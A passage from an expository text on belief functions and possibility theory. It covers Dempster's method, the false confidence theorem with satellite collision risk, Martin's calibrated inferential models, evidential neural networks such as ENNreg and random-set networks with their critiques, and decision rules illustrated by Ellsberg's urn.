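Cuzzolin also objects that the method yields only consonant belief functions and so does not use the full range of the theory. He thinks it belongs to possibility theory. Denœux's fuzzy reading is largely consistent with this, since it represents the sample as a single possibility distribution.

The third requirement also matters more than it may seem to. The second fixes only the shape of the contour function, so it also allows belief functions whose contour has the same shape but a lower peak. Choosing the least committed one is a cautious policy, and Dempster's own method does not follow it.

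### Dempster's auxiliary variable

Dempster's method starts from a description of how the data could have arisen. Each trial i has a number uᵢ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and succeeds if uᵢ ≤ θ. The probability of success is then θ, as in the model. The uᵢ are unobserved auxiliary variables.

Now suppose we have seen the ten results. Every success tells us that θ is at least its uᵢ, and every failure tells us that θ is below its uᵢ. A set of ten draws is therefore compatible with the data only if all seven draws for the successes are smaller than all three draws for the failures. This happens with probability 1/120. Dempster's rule discards the other draws and keeps the original distribution for the rest. If we sort the ten numbers as u₍₁₎ to u₍₁₀₎, all we know about θ is that it lies in the random interval

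[u₍₇₎, u₍₈₎].

The belief in "θ is at most 0.5" is the probability that u₍₈₎ ≤ 0.5, meaning that at least eight of ten uniform numbers are at most 0.5. This probability is 56/1,024. The plausibility is the probability that u₍₇₎ ≤ 0.5, which is 176/1,024.

| Method | Belief in "θ ≤ 0.5" | Plausibility of "θ ≤ 0.5" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative likelihood | 0 | 0.439 |
| Dempster's auxiliary variables | 0.055 | 0.172 |
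| Bayes with a uniform prior | 0.113 | 0.113 |

The contour function at θ is the probability that exactly seven of the ten numbers fall below θ, which is the binomial likelihood. Combining Dempster's belief function with a prior therefore also gives the Bayesian posterior. But the contour function peaks at 0.267, so Dempster's belief function is much more committed than the one based on the relative likelihood.

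Cuzzolin mainly objects that the auxiliary variables are unobservable and that the model doesn't determine them uniquely. We could instead generate the total number of successes from a single uniform number by inverting the total's distribution function. This changes the belief that θ lies between 0.5 and 0.9 from 0.759 to 0.758. The difference is negligible here but may not be in other models. The calculations also often require simulation. With continuous data, the random interval can collapse to a point. When θ is a normal mean, for instance, each value of the noise leaves exactly one possible θ, so the method returns an ordinary normal distribution centred on ȳ.

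### High belief in false statements

These methods give different results for the same ten trials. One way to judge them is to imagine repeating the experiment many times with θ fixed and count how often each method would assign high belief to a false claim. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) applies this test to the risk that two satellites collide.

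Operators estimate the relative position of two satellites at their closest approach, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation S in each of the two directions that matter. The satellites collide if the true distance between them is less than their combined radius, R. The standard calculation centres a normal distribution on the estimated position and uses it to find the probability of a collision. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, this probability is only 1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)). With S = 10R it cannot exceed 0.005, so the operator is always at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss each other, even when they are about to collide.

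Worse tracking data can make the calculated risk even smaller, because a wider distribution gives less probability to a small disc. Aerospace engineers call this probability dilution. The lower risk would make sense if the satellites' paths were random. A random push from a faulty thruster would probably save two satellites on a collision course, but recomputing their paths from poorer data would not.

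Even a low alarm threshold misses collisions when trajectory uncertainty is large. NASA's conjunction-assessment group treats a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this rule would flag 91.2% of head-on collisions when the trajectory uncertainty S is 10 times the combined radius R, 64.8% at S = 20R and none once S exceeds about 34R. For a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is about 170 metres, and trajectory uncertainties are usually in the hundreds of metres.

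The false confidence theorem generalises the example. It applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density on a continuous parameter. For every true value θ and any p and q below 1, there is a false statement to which the method gives belief of at least p in at least a proportion q of repeated samples. The proof uses a region around θ so small that the distribution almost always gives it very little probability. The statement "the parameter lies outside this region" is false, but because probabilities are additive, it receives all the remaining probability.

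A Bayesian posterior can also give high probability to false statements that people care about, not only to contrived ones. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) gives an example using linear regression on 25 observations. The true line has intercept 0.3 and slope 0.1, so it crosses zero at −3. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, a standard Bayesian posterior frequently gave high probability to the false statement that the line crosses zero above −1. The slope is smaller than its typical standard error of about 0.17, so the data barely determine the crossing point. A cautious method should give little belief to any narrow claim about it.

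The theorem is also limited to repeated samples with one fixed θ. If θ varies from case to case according to a known distribution and we use that distribution as the prior, statements with posterior probability 99.5% are true 99.5% of the time on average. Most close approaches end safely, so 99.5% could be a fair average for satellites, though it would not identify the dangerous cases. Balch and colleagues accept that a posterior based on such a prior may be a real frequency, and they say that users must check, case by case, whether false confidence affects the statements that matter to them.

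Avoiding false confidence requires giving up additivity, but that is not enough, as Dempster's method shows. If a fair coin is tossed 100 times, the method sets the plausibility of "θ = 0.5" to the binomial probability of the observed number of heads under θ = 0.5, which is at most 0.08. Whatever the result, the method therefore gives a belief of at least 0.92 to the false statement that the coin is biased.

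### A standard for calibration

The statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu proposed a standard, called validity, that excludes such cases. For every θ, every level α and every statement A that is false when θ is the true value,

P_θ(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α.

A false statement must not receive a belief of 0.95 or more in more than 5% of samples. Ordinary confidence regions meet this requirement if we interpret them as belief functions. A 95% region gives belief 0.95 to every set that contains it and belief 0 to every other set. A false statement can therefore receive belief 0.95 only when the region misses the true value, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

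Balch and colleagues therefore recommend drawing an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and acting when the two ellipsoids overlap, after allowing for the satellites' size. With a radius of four standard deviations, each ellipsoid contains the true position with probability 99.9%. If operators moved a satellite at every overlap, at most 0.227% of conjunctions would end in a collision.

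Martin and Liu's inferential models are a general way to obtain validity. The original version begins, like Dempster's method, with an equation that links the data to the parameter and an auxiliary variable. It then replaces each draw of the auxiliary variable with a random set that contains it, which makes the belief function less committed. For a normal mean with standard error 1, Dempster's equation is ȳ = θ + U. If we widen each draw of U to the interval from −|U| to |U|, then θ lies between ȳ − |U| and ȳ + |U|. The plausibility of θ becomes the probability that |U| is at least |ȳ − θ|, which is the two-sided p-value.

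The analyst still has to choose the equation and the random set, and Martin says that no one has yet found a justifiably optimal choice of random set. But he and Liu proved that only nested random sets are admissible for this purpose. Nested sets give a possibility distribution, so in later work Martin constructs the distribution directly from the likelihood.

### Does the likelihood method pass?

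We can work out the test exactly for normal means. If we estimate a vector of d means with independent normal errors, the relative likelihood of the true vector is exp(−C/2), where C has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This likelihood is at most 0.05 when C is at least −2 ln 0.05, or about 5.99. If the method were calibrated, this would happen in at most 5% of samples.

| Number of means | Chance that the true vector gets plausibility 0.05 or less |
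| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.816 |

With one mean, the relative likelihood is more conservative than necessary. With two means it is exactly calibrated, because exp(−C/2) is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. C tends to grow as means are added, so calibration fails with three or more. With ten means, 82% of samples lead to a belief of at least 0.95 in the false claim that the parameter differs from its true value.

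Denœux does not interpret the numbers as error rates, so to build a confidence region he uses the chi-squared distribution to choose where to cut the contour function. A 95% region contains all values with plausibility above 0.147 for one parameter, 0.05 for two and 0.020 for three. For other models this works approximately in large samples, by a theorem of Samuel Wilks. In the binomial case with θ = 0.3, the intended 95% region contained the true value 95.7% of the time with 50 draws and 95.1% with 1,000.

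His predictions have a similar property. If we cut the fuzzy focal sets at 0.147, then in about 95% of samples the belief in every event about the future observations should be no higher than the event's true probability. In a simulation that used 100 past draws to predict four new ones, this held in 94.96% of samples. The likelihood method can therefore support calibrated statements, but the same plausibility value means different things in different problems. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (Raner, 2026) describes this as the lack of a standard scale.

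### Martin's correction

Martin uses the relative likelihood only to rank the possible values of θ by how well they fit the data. He then asks how unusual that fit would be if θ were true. Let R(x, θ) be the relative likelihood of θ for the observed data x. The corrected contour function is

π_x(θ) = P_θ(R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ)),

where X is a new data set drawn from the model with parameter θ. It is the probability of getting data that fit θ no better than the actual data do. The best-fitting value still has plausibility 1.

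For normal means, the correction changes a relative likelihood of 0.05 to 0.014 with one mean, leaves it at 0.05 with two, and raises it to 0.112 with three. In the example with 7 successes in 10 trials, the results that fit θ = 0.5 no better than 7 successes are 0 to 3 and 7 to 10 successes. Their total probability when θ = 0.5 is 352/1,024, so the correction lowers the plausibility of "θ is at most 0.5" from 0.439 to 0.344.

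The corrected contour is valid for any sample size. For a given θ, π_x(θ) is the distribution function of R(X, θ), evaluated at its observed value. When θ is true, this value is at most α with probability at most α, by a standard result about p-values. The values of θ with π_x(θ) ≥ α therefore form a 1 − α confidence region. The guarantee holds simultaneously for all statements about θ, including those chosen after seeing the data.

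The satellite problem has two dimensions, so its relative likelihood needs no correction. The table compares the standard collision probability with the plausibility of a collision when the estimated miss distance is 10R.

| Tracking uncertainty S | Probability of collision | Plausibility of collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5R | 0.0027 | 0.20 |
| 10R | 0.0030 | 0.67 |
| 20R | 0.0011 | 0.90 |
| 100R | 0.00005 | 0.996 |

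Plausibility keeps rising as the data get worse, while the belief in a collision is 0 in every row. Suppose operators act whenever the plausibility exceeds 0.05, and the combined radius is 5 metres. With an uncertainty of 50 metres, they would act on any estimated miss below about 127 metres, compared with about 110 metres under NASA's threshold. With an uncertainty of 170 metres, they would act on any estimated miss below about 420 metres, while NASA's threshold would never trigger a manoeuvre. The plausibility rule leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres, so Balch and colleagues advise operators to collect more tracking data first if they have time.

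### What calibration costs

The correction violates two of Denœux's three requirements. Suppose the experimenter had planned to continue until the third failure, which came on the tenth trial. The likelihood is still proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, so the relative likelihood of θ = 0.5 is still 0.439. But the corrected plausibility of θ = 0.5 is 0.215 instead of 0.344, because a different set of results could have occurred. Critics of p-values have long objected to this dependence on data that nobody observed. A defender can reply that error rates are properties of a procedure, which includes the stopping rule.

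The corrected contour is also no longer proportional to the likelihood, so combining it with a prior by Dempster's rule doesn't generally give the Bayesian posterior. Multiplying the corrected contours of two samples doesn't generally give the contour for the pooled data either. The relative likelihood is therefore better suited to evidence that we plan to combine with other evidence, and the corrected contour to a final report whose error rate matters.

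A method that always returns total ignorance is valid but not useful. Martin and Jonathan Williams proved that in large samples, under standard conditions, the corrected contour approaches a Gaussian shape with the best attainable width. For small samples, Raner measures the average size of the α-cuts, which equals the volume under the contour function. For a normal mean with standard error 1, this volume is 2.51 for the relative likelihood and 1.60 for the corrected contour. With two means both volumes are 6.28, and with three they are 15.7 and 26.7. The correction therefore gives sharper conclusions about one mean and vaguer ones about three.

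Raner also proves that the corrected contour for normal means is minimax for losses that depend only on the distance from the true value, meaning that no valid contour has a lower worst-case risk for these losses. But the ranking of methods can change with the scale, so a contour that is efficient for θ under squared error may not be efficient for a function of θ such as its logarithm.

Computation is another obstacle. Outside simple models, we have to estimate π_x(θ) by simulating many data sets for each candidate θ, which becomes slow with several parameters. *An efficient Monte Carlo method for valid prior-free possibilistic statistical inference* (2025) is one attempt to speed this up. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) looks for ordinary probability distributions that approximate an inferential model. Such distributions are easier to sample from, but if they have bounded densities, the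 false confidence theorem applies to them, so their probabilities cannot be reliable for every statement.

Another difficulty arises when researchers use the data to choose the model before estimating its parameters. *Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) extends the approach to linear regressions where the model is chosen this way. It corrects contours built from pivots. A pivot is a function of the data and the parameter, and its distribution doesn't depend on the parameter. Exact pivots give exact calibration, and a separate result covers approximate pivots.

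## Predictions from machine-learning models

A model that predicts house prices may have been trained on thousands of flats and no castles. If it outputs only a mean and a variance, it will still give a price and a margin of error for a castle, and that margin may be narrow because no training example constrained it. A Gaussian random fuzzy number has a third parameter, the precision h, which can express how much relevant data the model had. The variance σ² can then describe only ordinary noise, such as the spread of prices among similar flats.

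### ENNreg: evidence from prototypes

ENNreg is a neural network for regression that outputs a Gaussian random fuzzy number for each input. In his July 2026 lecture on prediction, Denœux describes how it works:

1. The network learns K prototypes w₁, …, w_K, which are points that summarise the training inputs. It measures the similarity of a new input x to each one by sₖ = exp(−γₖ‖x − wₖ‖²), which is 1 at the prototype and falls towards 0 with distance.
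2. Each prototype predicts the output as Ñ(μₖ(x), σₖ², sₖhₖ), where μₖ(x) is a linear function of x. Its precision sₖhₖ fades with distance, so a remote prototype provides almost no information.
3. The network combines the K predictions by the generalised rule with hard normalisation, which gives

h(x) = Σ sₖhₖ

μ(x) = Σ sₖhₖ μₖ(x) / h(x)

σ²(x) = Σ (sₖhₖ)² σₖ² / h(x)²

This example has a single input variable and two prototypes, at 0 and 4, with γ = 0.25, h = 10 and σ² = 1 for both. The first always predicts 10 and the second always predicts 20. The last two columns compare the interval around μ(x) that has belief 0.95 with the 95% interval of a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

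| Input | μ(x) | σ²(x) | h(x) | Half-width, belief 0.95 | Half-width, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2 | 0.96 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.0012 | 70 | 2.0 |

At x = 10, far from both prototypes, the normal interval is as narrow as it is elsewhere, while the belief interval is too wide for anyone to rely on the prediction.

The middle row shows a weakness of hard normalisation, which ignores conflict. The prototypes disagree by 10 units, yet their combined variance is half that of either alone. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential time-to-event prediction with calibrated uncertainty quantification*, describe this version of the rule as an approximation for cases with little conflict. Training usually reduces such disagreements, since they would lead to a bad fit to observations near x = 2. But σ²(x) still depends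 on how many prototypes overlap at x, so it does not measure noise alone.

### How the network learns

For each training example, the loss uses a small interval around the observed output y:

−λ log Bel([y − ε, y + ε]) − (1 − λ) log Pl([y − ε, y + ε])

Both terms are necessary. Total ignorance gives every interval plausibility 1, so a network trained on plausibility alone could reach a perfect score by always predicting total ignorance. Belief always rises with the precision h, so a network trained on belief alone would make h as large as possible. Denœux typically sets λ to 0.9 and ε to 1% of the output's standard deviation.

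The full cost function adds a penalty on the average hₖ, which switches off unnecessary prototypes, and one on the average γₖ, which keeps the fitted curve smooth. If every γₖ is 0, the model becomes linear and every similarity is 1, so the precision is the same everywhere. The smoothness penalty can therefore make precision a weaker warning that an input is unfamiliar. Cross-validation, which sets the penalties' strength, won't detect this because it tests the model on parts of the same data set.

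### Starting from a likelihood instead

Denœux's other method applies the relative likelihood to neural networks. One network predicts the mean and another predicts the noise level. A Gaussian approximation of the relative likelihood converts uncertainty about the networks' weights into a precision for each prediction.

Linear regression shows how the two routes differ. With n observations, inputs centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and known noise variance σ², the precision of the prediction at x is

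h(x) = (n/σ²) / (1 + x²)

At x = 3, the precision is 10/σ² with 100 observations and 1,000/σ² with 10,000. It falls slowly with distance and grows with the amount of data, but it depends on the assumption that the straight line continues. ENNreg does not assume this and gives almost no precision far from its prototypes.

The likelihood approach is easier to justify statistically but harder to scale. Its Gaussian approximation needs a matrix with one row and one column per weight, so a million weights would require 10¹² entries. Denœux's worked example uses networks with 20 and 10 hidden units.

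### Regression results

The lecture compares ENNreg with four other neural methods on six standard data sets. The other methods include deep ensembles, which train several networks from different random starts and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty, and deep evidential regression, which trains one network to output a distribution over means and variances. The table gives the root-mean-square error and the negative log-likelihood, which also penalises poor uncertainty estimates. Lower is better for both.

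| Data set | Error: ENNreg | Error: ensemble | Error: deep evidential | Log-loss: ENNreg | Log-loss: ensemble | Log-loss: deep evidential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 2.87 | 3.28 | 3.06 | 2.53 | 2.41 | 2.35 |
| Energy | 1.06 | 2.09 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| Concrete | 5.10 | 6.03 | 5.85 | 3.38 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| Yacht | 0.44 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Wine | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
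| kin8nm | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −1.19 | −1.20 | −1.24 |

ENNreg has the lowest error of the five methods on every data set except Wine. It has the lowest log-loss only on Energy and Yacht, and the highest on Concrete. Deep evidential regression has the lowest log-loss on the other four data sets. Older methods also remain competitive on accuracy, with a random forest having an error of 4.64 on Concrete and 0.56 on Wine.

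These scores show that ENNreg is a good regression method. They barely test its main selling point, how it handles unfamiliar cases, because the test cases come from the same data sets as the training cases and few are likely to be unfamiliar.

### Survival times

Medical studies often end before every patient has died or relapsed, so for some patients we know only that the event had not happened by a certain date. Belief functions handle such censored data. For a patient still event-free at time t, the loss uses the belief and plausibility of the interval from t to infinity instead of those of a small interval around the exact event time.

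*An evidential time-to-event prediction model based on Gaussian random fuzzy numbers* adapts ENNreg in this way, using the logarithm of the survival time as its output. The model predicts a lower and an upper survival curve for each patient. Suppose the most plausible survival time is 60 months, σ = 0.5 on the log scale and h = 4. The belief that the patient survives 36 months is then 0.43, and the plausibility is 0.97. With h = 100, the belief is 0.78 and the plausibility is 0.90, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a probability of 0.85. A wider gap between belief and plausibility shows a doctor that the estimate rests on less evidence.

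The paper tests ENNreg on two breast-cancer data sets, METABRIC with 1,904 patients and GBSG with 2,232. Just over 40% of the patients in each are censored. ENNreg had the highest concordance index of seven methods on both, with 0.672 on METABRIC and 0.681 on GBSG. This index measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients has the event first, and guessing would score 0.5. ENNreg stood out less on calibration. Its integrated Brier score, which measures the error of the predicted survival probabilities, was 0.174 on GBSG, the same as the 1972 Cox model's.

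In a simulation with 2,000 cases, Huang and colleagues found that intervals with belief α contained the true time in at least a proportion α of cases. When half the cases were censored, the precision fell and the belief intervals became wider than the corresponding probability intervals, as they should when data are missing. The predicted times were also slightly too long.

The June 2026 model by Xing and colleagues combines tissue images with gene activity and sets h to 0 when a data type is missing. They trained it on four cancer cohorts after hiding parts of the data at random, for a total missing rate of 60%. The table gives the concordance index for test patients.

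| Cancer | Best rival, both data types | This model, both data types | This model, images only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast | 0.698 | 0.715 | 0.686 |
| Lung | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| Stomach | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.611 |
| Kidney | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.793 |

The model outperformed the other models on all four cancers, though by margins well below the variation between test folds, which was 0.06 to 0.11. For stomach and kidney cancer, it did better with images alone than with both data types. The fusion formula may contribute to this, because it adds the discounted precisions of the two sources however much their predictions differ. If the prediction is two years from the images and ten years from the genes, the combined prediction is just as precise as if the two had been equal.

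### Networks that assign masses to sets of classes

In classification, the unknown is one of a finite list of classes, so a network can predict an ordinary mass function. In *Random-Set Neural Networks*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) replace the last layer of an image classifier with outputs for sets of classes. If the true class is "cat", the training target is a belief of 1 for every set that contains "cat" and 0 for every other set.

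With 100 classes there are about 10³⁰ sets, so the method keeps only the single classes and a limited number of larger sets, those whose classes overlap most in the training images. It computes the masses from the predicted beliefs with the inversion formula, and the loss penalizes negative masses. To choose one class, the method divides each mass equally among the members of its set.

The network classified 93.5% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against 92.7% for an ensemble of five networks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the network scored 79.9% and the ensemble 78.8%. Manchingal and colleagues then mixed in images from other collections and measured how often an unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. This measure, AUROC, is 50 at chance and 100 when perfect.

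| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Random-set network | Ensemble of five | Standard network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers (SVHN) | 94.9 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10 and landscapes (Intel Image) | 97.4 | 94.3 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-O | 60.4 | 55.4 | 54.3 |

The uncertainty score in this table is the entropy of the final class probabilities, which can be computed for any classifier. The width Pl − Bel for the predicted class is specific to belief functions. It averaged 0.007 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.260 on house numbers, which separates the two clearly. On ImageNet and ImageNet-O it averaged 0.238 and 0.272, but the values vary so much that the difference is of little use.

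All the models had the same training schedule, which is fair but may have put baselines that need different settings at a disadvantage. The reported speed advantage is also questionable, because the ensemble took 13 seconds per image, while five copies of a standard network that takes 1.9 milliseconds should need about 10 milliseconds.

Conformal prediction is the other obvious alternative to belief functions. It uses a separate calibration sample to build sets of classes that contain the true class at a chosen rate, provided that new cases come from the same population as the sample. Manchingal and colleagues apply it to their network's probabilities to obtain this guarantee. None of the experiments in this section compares the two methods as alternatives, so it remains unclear whether belief functions add anything for a user who only needs reliable sets.

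The newest comparison is less favourable. Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues (2026), in *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks*, apply the method to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. They hide some classes during training and test whether the model is more uncertain about items from those classes. Taking the better score where a method has two, the random-set model beats a classical ensemble on five of nine data sets and loses on four. It isn't the best method on any of the nine, but it comes within 0.2 points of the best on three. The abstract nevertheless describes the model's uncertainty estimates as superior.

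Woodley and colleagues also tested the model on ROAD, a driving data set, with two classes of road user hidden. Entropy gave an AUROC of 66 for the random-set model and 43 for a standard network. The width Pl − Bel scored only 34, which is worse than guessing, because the model's intervals were narrower on average for the unseen classes (0.017) than for the familiar ones (0.094). When they trained on ROAD and took the unfamiliar objects from a second driving data set, width scored 8 and entropy 5, so the model's uncertainty was nearly always lower for the unfamiliar objects. In another experiment, on two of the nine graph data sets, a version that could assign masses only to single classes had the highest average AUROC, though its results varied more between runs.

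Comparing such methods is difficult because each has its own measure of uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) proposes a common score that adds the distance between a prediction and the truth to a penalty for vagueness. The ranking of methods can depend on the weight of the penalty, which users have to choose.

### The case against evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning, a large family of methods, has a similar goal and a confusingly similar name. These networks output the parameters of a probability distribution over probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, rather than a belief function. For a coin, a Dirichlet distribution has two parameters that act like counts of heads and tails. Parameters of 7 and 3 mean that the probability of heads is around 0.7, and parameters of 700 and 300 give the same estimate with much more confidence. One pass through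 one network therefore appears to give both a prediction and a measure of ignorance.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that training cannot produce a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty. A model can learn ordinary probabilities because outcomes are sampled from them and some losses are lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability. A distribution over probabilities instead describes the learner's own knowledge, and no data set contains samples from it.

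Several methods average an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution. Bengs and colleagues show that, for convex losses, concentrating the whole distribution on its mean never increases this average. Under such a loss, the best prediction after 7 heads in 10 tosses is complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.7, the same as after 7,000 heads in 10,000.

Most methods therefore add a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a prior. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive what several of these losses aim at when data are unlimited. For a coin with probability 0.7 of heads and a uniform prior, the result is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

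1 + 0.7ν and 1 + 0.3ν,

where ν is the inverse of the weight on the penalty. A Bayesian who had seen n tosses, 70% of them heads, would have the same formula with n in place of ν. The network's apparent sample size is thus a setting that the designer chose, and its stated ignorance never disappears however much data it receives.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extend the analysis to regression and counts. They conclude that the resulting measures may rank one input as less familiar than another, but that their absolute values have no meaning. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that the methods detect unfamiliar inputs in practice, despite estimating uncertainty poorly.

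### How far the criticism reaches

The theorems concern distributions over probabilities, so they don't apply directly to random-set networks or ENNreg. But both learn by minimising a loss on observed outcomes, and a similar calculation is possible for each.

Suppose that, among a random-set network's training images of a certain kind, 70% show cats and 30% show dogs. The loss treats each set of classes separately and is lowest when the belief in a set equals the proportion of images whose class belongs to it. The best beliefs are therefore 0.7 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat or dog", which leaves the pair with a mass of 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0. The best prediction is thus an ordinary probability distribution, however many images there are. Any mass on larger sets comes from imperfect fitting, which may be worse on unfamiliar inputs but need not be. That would explain why the width works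 on house numbers but fails on ROAD.

For ENNreg, suppose that all n observations share one input and the network has one prototype there. When ε is small, the belief in the interval around y is roughly proportional to h, and its plausibility is roughly proportional to 1/√h. With λ = 0.9, the average loss changes by

−0.9 log h + 0.1 × ½ log h = −0.85 log h,

so a larger h always helps until the penalty ξh outweighs it, at h ≈ 0.85/ξ. The number of observations doesn't appear. Ten observations and ten thousand give the same precision unless cross-validation selects a different ξ. With several well-separated prototypes, the precision of each depends on its share of the data and not on how many observations it has.

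The criticism thus applies to the level of the precision h but not to its decline with distance, which Denœux built into the network's structure. ENNreg's precision is useful for ranking inputs by familiarity, but the width of a belief interval needs checking against held-out data before anyone relies on it.

The likelihood-based approach avoids the problem because it derives the precision from the data instead of training a network to output it. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that a learner seems to need a prior to learn about its own ignorance. The relative likelihood needs no prior, but it gives a possibility distribution instead of a probability distribution, and it is not automatically calibrated. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) uses relative likelihood in classification to predict sets of probability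 distributions. It compares several such predictors on how often their sets cover the truth and how small the sets are, and reports strong detection of unfamiliar inputs.

Shen and colleagues suggest fixing the problem differently, by training many models on resampled versions of the data and then teaching one evidential network to imitate the spread of their predictions. This improved the network's performance but loses much of the computational saving that made evidential networks attractive.

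## Choosing an action with belief functions

A survival model may give a patient a belief of 0.43 and a plausibility of 0.97 of living another three years. A doctor choosing between two treatments needs a way to turn such numbers into a decision. With ordinary probabilities, the standard rule is to maximise expected utility. We give each outcome a utility, which is a number for how desirable it is, weight the utilities by the probabilities, and choose the act with the highest total. A belief function doesn't fix the probability of every outcome, so the same calculation usually gives a range of expected utilities for each act. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews many ways of choosing between such ranges. They all reduce to maximising expected utility when every focal set contains only one answer, but can disagree sharply otherwise.

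### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. You first choose between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. You then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Most people take red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, the two bets with a known chance of winning.

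No probability distribution fits both choices. Preferring red to black means that red is more probable than black. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that black is more probable than red, since both bets include yellow. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility. According to this principle, if two acts pay the same in some case, the size of that common payment shouldn't affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also pay $100 for yellow.

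The belief function for the urn has a mass of 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. For an act f with utility u(f(θ)) when the answer is θ,

lower expected utility = the sum of m(A) × (the lowest u(f(θ)) in A) over all focal sets A

upper expected utility = the sum of m(A) × (the highest u(f(θ)) in A) over all focal sets A

If we measure utility in dollars, the four bets have these values:

| Bet | Pays on red | Pays on black | Pays on yellow | Lower | Upper |
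| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If we interpret belief as a lower bound on probability, the two values are also the lowest and highest expected utilities over the credal set. The black bet has an expected value of $0 if all 60 unknown balls are yellow and $66.70 if they are all black.

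### When the focal sets are fuzzy

With fuzzy focal sets, we compute the lowest and highest utilities on each α-cut and average them over α:

lower expected utility = the sum of m(F̃) × ∫₀¹ (the lowest u(f(θ)) in the α-cut of F̃) dα

The upper value uses the highest utility in each cut. This method applies Denœux's (2022) definitions of the lower and upper expectations of a random fuzzy number to the utility of an act.

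Suppose a trustworthy helper glimpses the drawn ball and says that it "didn't look very yellow". We represent this by a fuzzy set with degree 1 for red, 1 for black and 0.4 for yellow. Combining it with the urn leaves the two masses unchanged but turns {black, yellow} into a fuzzy set with degree 1 for black and 0.4 for yellow. Its α-cut is {black, yellow} for α up to 0.4 and {black} above that. The bet on black therefore has a lower value of 2/3 × (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 100) = 40 and an upper value of 66.7. The bet on red or yellow now ranges from 33.3 to 60. The bets on red and on "black or yellow" keep their values of 33.3 and 66.7, so black beats red and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" even in the least favourable case.

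*Robust optimization with belief functions* (Goerigk, Guillaume and colleagues, 2023) uses the same cuts to reduce fuzzy problems to ordinary ones. In this example, the cuts split the fuzzy focal set's mass into 0.267 on {black, yellow} and 0.4 on {black}.

If utility is linear in a quantity described by a Gaussian random fuzzy number, the expected utility interval can be computed directly from that number's lower and upper expectations.

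### Rules that rank every act

The simplest rules reduce each focal set to one number and average these numbers, weighted by the masses. They differ only in how they compute that number. In the table, β is the weight on the worst case, called the pessimism index, which Leonid Hurwicz proposed for decisions under total ignorance.

| Rule | Value of a focal set | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
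| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | lowest utility | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Best case | highest utility | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Hurwicz, β = 0.7 | 0.7 × lowest + 0.3 × highest | 33.3 | 20 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Pignistic | average utility | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The worst-case rule reproduces the usual choices, and the best-case rule reverses both. Hurwicz's rule reproduces the usual choices for any β above 1/2 and gives two ties at exactly 1/2, but there is no obvious way to choose β. One proposal sets β equal to a measure of how imprecise the evidence is, which gives 2/3 for the black bet and yields the usual choices. Denœux considers this proposal weakly justified.

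Thomas Strat proposed reading β as the probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. In the urn, β = 0.7 would then mean that a ball that isn't red has a 30% chance of being black if someone bets on black, and a 30% chance of being yellow if someone bets on red or yellow. Both can't be true of the same urn, because the two chances must add up to 100%, so β is better understood as an attitude towards missing information.

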